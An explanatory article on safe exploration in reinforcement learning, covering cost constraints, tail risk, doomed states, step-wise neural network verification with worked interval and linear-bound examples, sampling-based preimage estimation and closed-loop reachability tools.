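# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning by reachability analysis and retraining from unsafe states

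## What does safe exploration mean, and what makes a state unsafe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well they worked. The agent learns by trial and error, and in some settings its errors can wreck equipment or injure people. Safe exploration is the problem of limiting those errors. Two techniques for doing this are reachability analysis, which computes everything a trained agent could do from a whole region of situations, and retraining from unsafe states, which gives the agent extra practice in situations where it has failed or would fail.

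### The learning loop

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a cluttered room to reach a target. It carries a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object along each of several beams. The *state* at each time step includes the robot's position and speed and the positions of the obstacles. The agent observes part of the state (the lidar distances, plus the direction and distance of the target) and picks an *action*: forward, left or right. The rule that maps observations to actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. The action changes the state, the agent receives a reward, and the loop repeats until the robot reaches the target, crashes or runs out of time. One such run is an *episode*.

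In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot of this kind. In the usual set-up, as they describe it, the reward depends on the distance to the target, collisions bring a penalty, and each episode starts at a random place. The probabilities with which episodes begin in each state are called the *start-state distribution*. The robot needs many collisions around the same spot to learn to avoid them, but uniformly random starts seldom bring it back to the same tight corner.

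Most training takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. A simulated robot can crash a hundred thousand times, and the only cost is electricity. The programmer can also place it in any state, such as half a metre from a wall at full speed, which is hard to do with a real machine.

Two training algorithms appear often in this literature, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both run the current policy for a batch of steps, estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state, and make the better actions more probable. Both also keep each update small, because the estimates describe the old policy and become unreliable once the new one behaves very differently. TRPO limits a measure of distance between the old and new action probabilities,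 while PPO achieves a similar effect with less computation by using an objective that doesn't reward large changes.

### Harm during training and harm afterwards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem best given what the agent knows, but that teach it about its environment. These actions are informative but risky because the agent does not understand their consequences well. In an Atari game, the worst outcome is a lost score, but a robot helicopter may crash into the ground. In other settings, a bad action may trap the agent in a state it cannot leave.

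Standard exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some fraction of the time, and R-max treats untried actions as if they were good. Amodei and colleagues thought that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan for a long stretch, could do more harm than random actions. Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), a post about their paper, gives the example of a cleaning robot, which may try out ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in a power socket.

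A little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers can also give a helicopter a fixed routine that takes over near the ground. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they probably cannot do for an agent that runs a power grid.

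"Safe exploration" covers two aims, and a method can pursue one while neglecting the other. The stricter aim is for the agent to do no harm at any step of training, and the looser one is for the finished policy to be safe when deployed. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) want both in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a method that delivers only a safe final policy is enough when there is an accurate simulation to train on, but that many real systems have none.

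The two aims need separate measurements. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei measure how often the final policy does something unsafe and, separately, the rate of unsafe steps over the whole of training. Suppose a robot spends 20,000 of its million training steps in contact with furniture and then never touches anything again. Its final policy has no unsafe steps, but its training rate is 2%. That rate might matter most if the robot trains in a real kitchen, but it doesn't matter in simulation.

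Even the training rate doesn't show how long the agent stays in unsafe states at a time. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths through a forbidden zone with similar totals of unsafe steps. The longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is eight on one path and three on the other. They argue that the longer run is more harmful and teaches the agent less, since the agent learns most about a boundary by moving along it.

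The aims can also conflict, because an agent that has rarely been near a wall may not know what to do beside one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports an experiment on this, in which agents learned from a person's labels which states were unsafe. Some agents could ask only about states they had visited. They seldom reached unsafe states, so they learned little about them and crashed often once deployed. Agents trained by the paper's method asked about synthetic trajectories instead. They recognised every unsafe state in the test data without having visited any during training. A learner therefore needs information about unsafe states, but visiting them is only one way to get it.

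Retraining from unsafe states gathers information about those states by visiting them. It is meant to make the finished policy safe, but it deliberately sends the agent back towards danger, so people normally do it in a simulator. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, however, because no simulator captures every complex situation.

### Cost, and a limit on it

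Ray and colleagues have two objections to discouraging collisions by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each one. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety: one that is too small leaves the agent reckless, and one that is too large may stop it from learning anything. Second, even if a fixed penalty eventually yields a safe policy, it doesn't ensure that the agent meets a safety requirement during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to fix the acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it.

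To do this, researchers keep a second signal, the *cost*, apart from the reward. In the simplest version it is 1 on every step at which the agent breaks the safety requirement and 0 otherwise. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of an episode under policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost, and $d$ for the limit that the designer chooses. The constrained problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

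Most of the algorithms in this area solve it with a Lagrangian penalty, which turns the limit into an adjustable fine $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ in proportion to how far the average cost is above its limit. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, $\lambda$ rises by 0.15. When the average cost drops below 25, $\lambda$ decreases, but never below zero.

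The Lagrangian penalty keeps cost close to the limit but lowers reward. Ray and colleagues tested it on 18 simulated robot tasks and scaled the results so that ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1 on every measure. On that scale, PPO with the penalty exceeded the cost limit by 0.026 and earned a reward of 0.24, while TRPO with the penalty exceeded it by 0.018 and earned 0.33. The rate of unsafe steps over the whole of training fell to about a quarter of ordinary PPO's, so learning was safer but still far from harmless.

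A more basic problem is that someone has to write the cost function, and the agent will ignore any hazard the designer forgets. Ray and colleagues address this by conjecturing that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets.

### What an average hides

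The limit $d$ applies to the average cost per episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. The average is 10, which is below a limit of 25, but one episode in ten incurs four times the limit. The Lagrangian penalty cannot correct for this because $\lambda$ depends only on the average, and at an average of 10 the penalty would decrease.

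To fix the measurement, they report the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, it is 100. They then ran policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with 100 episodes per policy and a cost limit of 25. The worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

Those figures need some care because most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average. Only constrained policy optimization (CPO), a relative of TRPO, shows the pattern of the small example, and only on one task. Its average cost there was 19, but the cost for its worst tenth was 139. It also barely did the task, earning a reward of 2.9 while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

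An algorithm can apply the limit directly to the worst episodes, as *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does. Whether this helps seems to depend on the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried stronger constraints, some aimed at the worst episodes, in a room dense with hazards, and the reward collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes met the limit. On two simulated running tasks, several methods met the limit and kept the reward.

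CVaR is still an average over episodes, and which episodes occur depends on the start-state distribution. If a starting position always leads to a crash, at a cost of 100, but comes up once in 100,000 episodes, it adds 0.001 to the average cost and will almost certainly not appear in a test of 100 episodes. Finding such a position requires checking particular states.

### Unsafe states and doomed states

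An *unsafe state* is one that breaks the stated safety requirement. People decide which states are unsafe. For the lidar robot, these are all the states in which it touches an obstacle, and for a hospital system they might be a range of blood glucose levels.

Avoiding the listed unsafe states is not enough to keep an agent safe. For example, a car at speed $v$ with maximum braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with 8 m/s² of braking, that is $400/16 = 25$ metres. If the car is 10 metres from a wall that spans the road, it has not hit anything yet, so its state is not listed as unsafe. But even with the brakes full on, it will hit the wall a little over half a second later, at about 15 m/s.

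A state is *doomed* if it is not yet unsafe but no sequence of actions from it avoids an unsafe state. Papers more often call such a state "irrecoverable". Thomas and colleagues define it in nearly these words, for systems without randomness. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) defines a state as viable if some policy, started there, stays safe forever, and as irrecoverable if it is neither viable nor already unsafe. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car at 80 km/h one metre from the curb.

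Doomed states are hard to list because they depend on the physics as well as on which states people choose to call unsafe. Thomas and colleagues deliberately do not ask the engineer to list them, since that would require knowing the system's dynamics. They do assume that an agent in a doomed state will reach an unsafe one within some fixed number of steps. This assumption is reasonable for the car, which can stop from 20 m/s in 2.5 seconds. If a crash is unavoidable, it will happen within that time, or 25 steps for an agent that acts ten times a second.

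Speed matters as much as distance here. At 10 m/s the same car stops in 6.25 metres, so it can stop before hitting a wall 10 metres away. A policy that receives only the current lidar distances cannot distinguish the two situations. The ordinary cost signal does not distinguish them either, because it stays at 0 until contact. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* uses two thresholds so that the agent gets a warning before a collision.

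A doomed state is also different from an irreversible one. Some researchers count an agent as safe only if it can always return to where it was. Ray and colleagues reject that as a general definition because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

The most important states for training are those in which an escape exists but the policy misses it. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the car has 5 metres more than it needs to stop, a distance it covers in a quarter of a second. A policy that waits half a second before braking travels 10 metres and can no longer stop in time. More training can fix this because the fault is in the policy. The extra episodes have to begin early enough for a different action to prevent the crash, which is no longer possible if they start 10 metres from the wall at that speed.

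Tests alone cannot rule out rare failures (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*), so a verifier examines a whole region of states at once. It returns the parts where the policy fails or where the verifier could not prove the policy safe. Retraining can start new episodes in those parts, or around crashes recorded during training, and a second check then shows whether the new policy still fails in that region.

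## How can a network's decisions be checked over a whole region of states?

Step-wise verification covers a whole region of states by treating the policy as a mathematical function. Given a network $f$, a region $X$ of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, it determines whether every input in $X$ produces outputs that meet the requirement. It checks single decisions and does not cover what happens after the action. Most tools for verifying policies work this way. Only three of the methods in the table from Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey check more than one step.

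### Writing the requirement down

The lidar robot's network scores three actions, $y_0$ for forward, $y_1$ for left and $y_2$ for right, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. To check the rule "do not drive forward when an obstacle is ahead", the designer first has to express "an obstacle is ahead" in numbers. Marzari and colleagues start from one set of readings with an obstacle straight in front and let every input vary a little around it, to allow for sensor noise. The region $X$ is then a box, with one interval per input. For example, if a reading of 1 means the sensor's full range, the interval for the middle beam might be $[0.05, 0.15]$. The designer can also include every possible target direction in the region.

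The requirement is that $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$ for every input in $X$. A counterexample is an input in $X$ for which $y_0 \ge y_1$ and $y_0 \ge y_2$. Most tools take the requirement in this negated form and search for an input that satisfies it. A result of "sat" (satisfiable) therefore means that a failure exists, and "unsat" means that the policy is safe throughout $X$.

Such a proof shows only that the policy follows the stated rule within the stated box. The rule above allows the robot to turn left into a second obstacle, so the designer needs further rules for obstacles at the sides. If the box contains only states in which the robot is too close to stop or turn, the policy can pass the check and still crash every time. The box therefore has to include states far enough from the obstacle for the robot to avoid it by turning.

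### Interval propagation by hand

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the calculation works. Let $x$ lie in $[0, 1]$ and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2,$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The requirement is $y \le 0.8$. Up to $x = 0.5$ the neuron $h_2$ is zero and $y = x$. Beyond that, $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The true range of $y$ is therefore $[0, 0.5]$, and the requirement holds.

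The range of a network with hundreds of neurons can't be read off this way. Interval propagation instead works through the network layer by layer, keeping only the smallest and largest value that each neuron could take. Here $h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 0.5]$. The upper bound on $y$ is the largest $h_1$ minus the smallest $h_2$, which is $1 - 0 = 1$. The lower bound is the smallest $h_1$ minus the largest $h_2$, which is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. The resulting interval, $[-0.5, 1]$, is an over-approximation that contains the true range but is three times as wide. Since it extends past 0.8, it can't show whether the true range does too.

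The error comes from treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently. For $y$ to equal 1, $h_1$ would have to be 1 and $h_2$ would have to be 0. No input meets both conditions, because $h_1$ is 1 only at $x = 1$ and $h_2$ is 0 only when $x \le 0.5$.

Repeating the calculation on smaller pieces of $X$ proves the requirement:

| Piece of $X$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[0, 0.5]$ | $[0, 0.5]$ | $0$ | $[0, 0.5]$ |
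| $[0.5, 0.75]$ | $[0.5, 0.75]$ | $[0, 0.25]$ | $[0.25, 0.75]$ |
| $[0.75, 1]$ | $[0.75, 1]$ | $[0.25, 0.5]$ | $[0.25, 0.75]$ |

Splitting helps because inputs in the same small piece are close together, so combining $h_1$ from one input with $h_2$ from another causes less error. On a piece of width $w$ above 0.5, the computed interval runs from $0.5 - w$ to $0.5 + w$, so halving the piece halves the error. Tighter requirements need more pieces. To prove $y \le 0.51$, the pieces above 0.5 can be at most 0.01 wide, and repeated halving produces 64 of them. The requirement $y \le 0.5$ is also true, but this method can't prove it with any number of splits, because some error always remains.

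The general procedure is *branch and bound*. The verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs over a region of states. If every output within the bounds meets the requirement, the region is safe, and if every one breaks it, the whole region is unsafe. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

### Better bounds and exact solvers

Linear relaxation keeps some of the information that intervals throw away. Each neuron gets an upper and a lower bound that are linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the worked network, $h_1$ is exactly $x$, since $x$ is never negative. The neuron $h_2$ bends at $x = 0.5$, so the method traps it between two straight lines. The upper line is $0.5x$. The lower line can be $\alpha(x - 0.5)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting the lower line into $y = x - h_2$ gives

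$$y \le x - \alpha(x - 0.5).$$

With a slope of $\alpha = 0$, this gives only $y \le 1$, which is no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha = 1$, the $x$ cancels and a single pass proves the exact bound $y \le 0.5$, which interval splitting could never prove.

The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is the α in its name. In a larger network, many neurons switch between zero and positive inside the region and even the best slopes leave the bounds loose, so the tool also uses branch and bound. It can split on a neuron instead of an input, treating "$h_2$ is zero" and "$h_2$ is positive" as separate cases, and the β part uses these constraints to tighten the bounds. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

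Exact solvers use the fact that each ReLU has only two cases. Once the solver fixes a case for every neuron, the network is linear and standard methods can check it. The solver searches through the combinations of cases and returns a counterexample if one exists, which is useful for debugging. The worked network needs only two combinations, because $h_1$ stays on one side of zero. When $h_2$ is zero, $y = x \le 0.5$, and when $h_2$ is positive, $y = 0.5$. A network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Computing bounds first reduces this number, because a neuron shown to stay on one side of zero throughout $X$ needs only one case.

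In practice the two approaches overlap. Branch and bound also gives exact answers if it splits on every undecided neuron, and most tools search quickly for counterexamples before attempting a proof. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) use the term "falsification" for such a search without a proof. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

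### How hard is the problem?

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that could do it quickly in every case would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

In 3-SAT, one of these puzzles, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list, such as "A, or not B, or C", holds. A network can encode this with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(B - A - C)$ then equals 1 if that condition fails and 0 otherwise, so a network with one such neuron per condition can count the failures. Extra neurons exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The pair from the worked network can do this because $h_1 - 2h_2$ is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive everywhere between. If a verifier proves that no valid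 input gives zero failures, the puzzle has no solution.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't determine how long a particular policy will take to check. Results from VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, are better evidence. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

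The competition's ACAS Xu problems are the closest to a small control policy. They concern 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, each with five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 neurons. When researchers first posed these problems, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools each solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139, so the other 85 needed more than one pass of bounds.

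Verification tools still can't solve some problems. On a new set of 60 problems about image classifiers, the best tool solved 38, or 63%. That figure exaggerates the difficulty, since 18 of the 60 were included because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds. The 60 came from a pool of 60,000, about 5% of which had timed out. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved 18 out of 18 problems on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems varied only one pixel. The number of neurons that can switch within the region matters more, and it grows with the region.

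For policies trained by reinforcement learning, Marzari and colleagues compared the run times of verification tools on three simulated control tasks and ACAS Xu. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, tools based on bound propagation became faster than exact solvers as the number of checks grew. This difference in speed matters to anyone who wants to check a policy repeatedly during training.

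### How far to trust a verdict of "safe"

A sound algorithm never calls an unsafe region safe, but a program that implements it can have bugs that lead to wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate had 955 of these, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual searches miss them.

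Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the deployed network computes with limited precision. Because of rounding, an input close to the boundary of the requirement can count as a violation on one machine and pass on another. The organisers therefore ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample's output missed a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, they awarded the points but did not let it overturn another tool's proof. The designer of a policy can reduce the problem by requiring a margin, such as $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0 + 0.001$.

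### From yes or no to how much

Suppose the network in the worked example must satisfy $y \le 0.4$ instead of $y \le 0.8$. The network now fails, and a solver returns one counterexample, perhaps $x = 1$. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) object in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that yes-or-no verification gives the same verdict for a network that fails only in a small patch around the counterexample and one that fails almost everywhere.

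The *violating share* is the fraction of the region's volume in which the policy breaks the requirement. In the example network, $y$ exceeds 0.4 whenever $x$ does, so the violating share is 60%.

Branch and bound can find this number and also show where the violations are. With interval propagation on sixteen equal pieces of $[0, 1]$, the six lowest are safe, the nine highest violate throughout, and the piece from 0.375 to 0.4375 remains undecided. The violating share is therefore between 56.25% and 62.5%, and each further split of the undecided piece narrows this range.

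This works well with one input because only one piece contains the boundary between safe and unsafe. With ten inputs, the boundary is a nine-dimensional surface. If each input's range is divided into sixteen intervals, a surface that runs all the way across the region passes through at least $16^9$ boxes, or about 69 billion. Exact enumeration therefore soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows.

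Counting the violations is #P-hard (read "sharp-P"), which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP, since a count also shows whether there are any violations. Listing the violating regions is at least as hard as counting them. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a constant factor of the true count, because it would have to distinguish zero violations from one.

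Ten thousand randomly sampled states can estimate a 60% share of the region with a standard error of about half a percentage point, however many inputs the network has. But random sampling, like any test, can miss rare failures. The overall estimate also doesn't show where the violations are, and retraining requires their locations.

### Finding the regions by sampling

A *preimage* is the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. *PREMAP* (2024) gives the example of all the car positions from which a controller decides to drive left. Computing an exact preimage requires splitting the input space into every piece on which the network is linear. The PREMAP tool instead uses linear bounds to construct simpler shapes that lie inside the preimage or enclose it. This method is not complete, but it is sound, so every point in an inner shape belongs to the preimage.

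ε-ProVe, the method that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues propose, gives up soundness as well. It follows branch and bound but replaces the computed bounds with sampled ones. For each box, it draws $n$ random inputs, runs the network on them and records the smallest and largest output. If all the sampled outputs are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all are unsafe, it labels the box unsafe. It splits mixed boxes until they reach a minimum size.

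In the worked network with $y \le 0.4$, every sample from $[0.5, 1]$ gives exactly 0.5. ε-ProVe therefore labels that half of the region unsafe at once, whereas interval propagation could do so only on pieces narrower than 0.1. Samples are outputs the network actually produces, so they don't have the looseness that makes computed bounds inconclusive, but they can miss the highest and lowest outputs in the region.

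A result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942 limits how much they miss. Suppose that less than a fraction $R$ of a box is safe. The chance that $n$ independent random points all land in the safe part is then less than $R^n$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, the method needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

For $R = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, 459 points are needed. If all 459 are safe, then with 99% confidence at least 99% of the box is safe. The number of points doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has or how complicated the network is.

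A box that passes the test can still contain unsafe states. If 0.5% of its volume is unsafe, it passes the 459-point test about one time in ten, and the pass is correct by the method's standard because 99.5% of the box is safe. The confidence level applies to each box separately. Someone who tests a thousand boxes and wants 99% confidence in all of them together can set $\delta$ to 0.00001 for each, which raises the number of points per box to 1,146.

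ε-ProVe can also return an enormous number of small boxes, sometimes enough to exhaust a computer's memory. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, designed RF-ProVe to return fewer and larger ones. It labels a random sample of inputs by running the network and then trains a collection of decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the region into boxes by a series of cuts on single inputs. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that contain only inputs of the wanted kind, tops up any that hold fewer than $n$ with fresh random points, and discards a box if even one fresh point has the wrong label. Different trees cut the region differently, so the method can choose from many candidate boxes.

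Marzari and colleagues report how much of the unsafe preimage each method covered, and how long it took. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. The approximate methods produced these results:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 75.5% in 32.4 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
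| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 75.1% in 85.4 s | 76.5% in 12.2 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (an aircraft rejoining a formation) | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

Most of the time saved on VCAS comes from accepting an incomplete answer. PREMAP, whose regions are incomplete but contain no errors, was about 500 times faster than exact enumeration. ε-ProVe, which also gives up soundness, was another 20 times faster on VCAS, but only two and a half times faster than PREMAP on the formation task. Between 0.02% and 0.5% of the volume that the sampling methods returned was wrong. The comparison also needs some caution because the survey's lead author helped develop both sampling methods.

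Whether these losses matter depends on the purpose. To choose where to retrain, a list that covers three quarters of the unsafe volume with an error of 0.3% is probably good enough, since a few wasted episodes do no harm. The same list is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because the missing quarter may include states the robot will meet. SobolBox, a competition entrant that also infers safety from sampled outputs, illustrates the risk. Its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, and the organisers penalised two of its answers on one benchmark of 21 problems.

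### A share of volume

A violating share of 60% means that the policy breaks the requirement in 60% of the region. The policy may fail more or less often than that in use, because a robot visits some states often and others never. The network in the worked example breaks the requirement $y \le 0.4$ on every step if $x$ is always above 0.4, but on only one step in 1,000 if $x$ stays below 0.4 on the other 999.

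The violating share also depends on the region the designer chooses. Extending the region from $[0, 1]$ to $[-0.5, 1]$ adds only safe inputs, for which $y = 0$, and lowers the share from 60% to 40% without changing the network. Two policies' shares are therefore comparable only if both policies are checked against the same requirement on the same region.

With lidar the problem is worse, because a box of readings contains many combinations that no real room could produce. If each beam varies independently, the box includes patterns in which neighbouring beams alternate between near and far. A policy may fail on these patterns without any danger to the robot, but the failures still count towards the violating share. A policy can also have a tiny violating share that is concentrated in a doorway the robot uses every day. Finding out which states the policy actually reaches requires a model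 of how the robot moves, and closed-loop verification includes one.

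## How can a policy be checked over many steps in its environment?

Closed-loop verification checks the policy together with a model of its environment. Checking single steps isn't enough, because a series of actions can end in a crash even if each one satisfies a sensible rule. Suppose the lidar robot drives down a corridor with a metre of free space on either side, and a verifier has proved that no single step moves it more than 3 centimetres sideways. If the robot drifts 2 centimetres to the left on every step, it never breaks the rule but reaches the wall at step 50. A policy can also get stuck in front of a wide obstacle by alternating between left and right turns, even though either turn is safe. Marzari and colleagues point out that each action affects which states the policy encounters next, so small errors can compound over a long run.

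### Following a set of states

Let $\pi(s)$ be the action that the policy takes in state $s$, and let $f(s, a)$ be the environment model, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Starting from a set $X_0$ of possible initial states, the states reachable after each further step are

$$X_{t+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) : s \in X_t \,\}.$$

The calculation runs for a horizon of $n$ steps. Under a safety requirement, the system must never leave a safe set, so all of $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_n$ must lie inside it. Under a reach requirement, every initial state must lead to a goal within $n$ steps. The simplest way to prove this is to find one step $k \le n$ at which all of $X_k$ lies inside the goal. Designers can write both requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time, using the operators "always" and "eventually", and can combine them,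 as in "always avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the target".

Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation to find, so most tools compute over-approximations and may raise a false alarm when the computed set is too large.

### How the error grows

A simple example is a system with one state variable, $x' = x + u$, where $x'$ is the next state and the policy chooses $u = -0.5x$. The initial states are $[-1, 1]$ and the safety limit is $|x| \le 2$. Substituting the policy into the model gives $x' = 0.5x$, so the true set of reachable states halves in width at every step and the system is safe.

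Interval propagation handles $x$ and $u$ separately. From $x \in [-1, 1]$ it computes $u \in [-0.5, 0.5]$, and adding the two intervals gives $x' \in [-1.5, 1.5]$. The upper end would require $x = 1$ and $u = 0.5$ at the same time, but at $x = 1$ the policy chooses $u = -0.5$. The next step starts from the enlarged set and repeats the mistake:

| Step | True set | Computed with intervals |
|---|---|---|
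| 0 | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| 1 | $[-0.5, 0.5]$ | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ |
| 2 | $[-0.25, 0.25]$ | $[-2.25, 2.25]$ |
| 10 | about $\pm 0.001$ | about $\pm 58$ |

The interval calculation raises a false alarm at step 2. Splitting the initial set helps less than it does for single decisions, because every piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. A proof for 10 steps needs 29 equal pieces, and one for 20 steps needs 1,663. With four state variables that all behave like this one, a 10-step proof needs $29^4$ boxes, or about 700,000.

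### Zonotopes and Taylor models

The remedy is to track how the quantities depend on each other. A *zonotope* describes a set as a centre plus multiples of shared factors, each ranging over $[-1, 1]$. In the example, $x = \varepsilon$ and $u = -0.5\varepsilon$, with the same $\varepsilon$ in both. Adding them gives $x' = 0.5\varepsilon$, which is exact, as is the result at every later step.

A policy with ReLU neurons loses some of this precision. Suppose that $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. On $[-1, 1]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$, so the zonotope represents it as $0.5\varepsilon + 0.25 + 0.25\eta$, where $\eta$ is a new factor that covers the gap between the two lines. The next state is then

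$$x' = 0.5\varepsilon - 0.25 - 0.25\eta,$$

which ranges over $[-1, 0.5]$. The true range is $[-1, 0]$, and intervals give $[-2, 1]$. Every neuron that switches within the set adds a factor like $\eta$, so a tool that runs for many steps eventually has to merge factors and gives up some of the links between variables.

Zonotopes are linear in their factors, but the physics is often nonlinear. A *Taylor model* represents a quantity as a polynomial in the initial state, and often in time, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. For an angle $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.5 radians, $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^3/6$ approximates $\sin\varepsilon$ with an error of at most 0.00026. The best straight line has an error of about 0.005, roughly twenty times as large. Taylor models can also bound the state between decisions, while the physics continues and the action stays fixed.

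Current tools mix these representations. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physics and zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also contain products of factors. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models of the physics with linear bounds on the network, computed by methods from the same family as α,β-CROWN. POLAR, an older tool, uses polynomials for both the network and the physics. NNV uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes with extra linear constraints on the factors.

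### What the tools can prove

The best comparison comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) did on 12 benchmarks. NNV took part the year before (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The table gives the time three of the four tools needed for a proof. "No proof" includes benchmarks for which a tool reported no result.

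| Task | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, 1 s | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor drone, 5 s | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, standard training, 6 s | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
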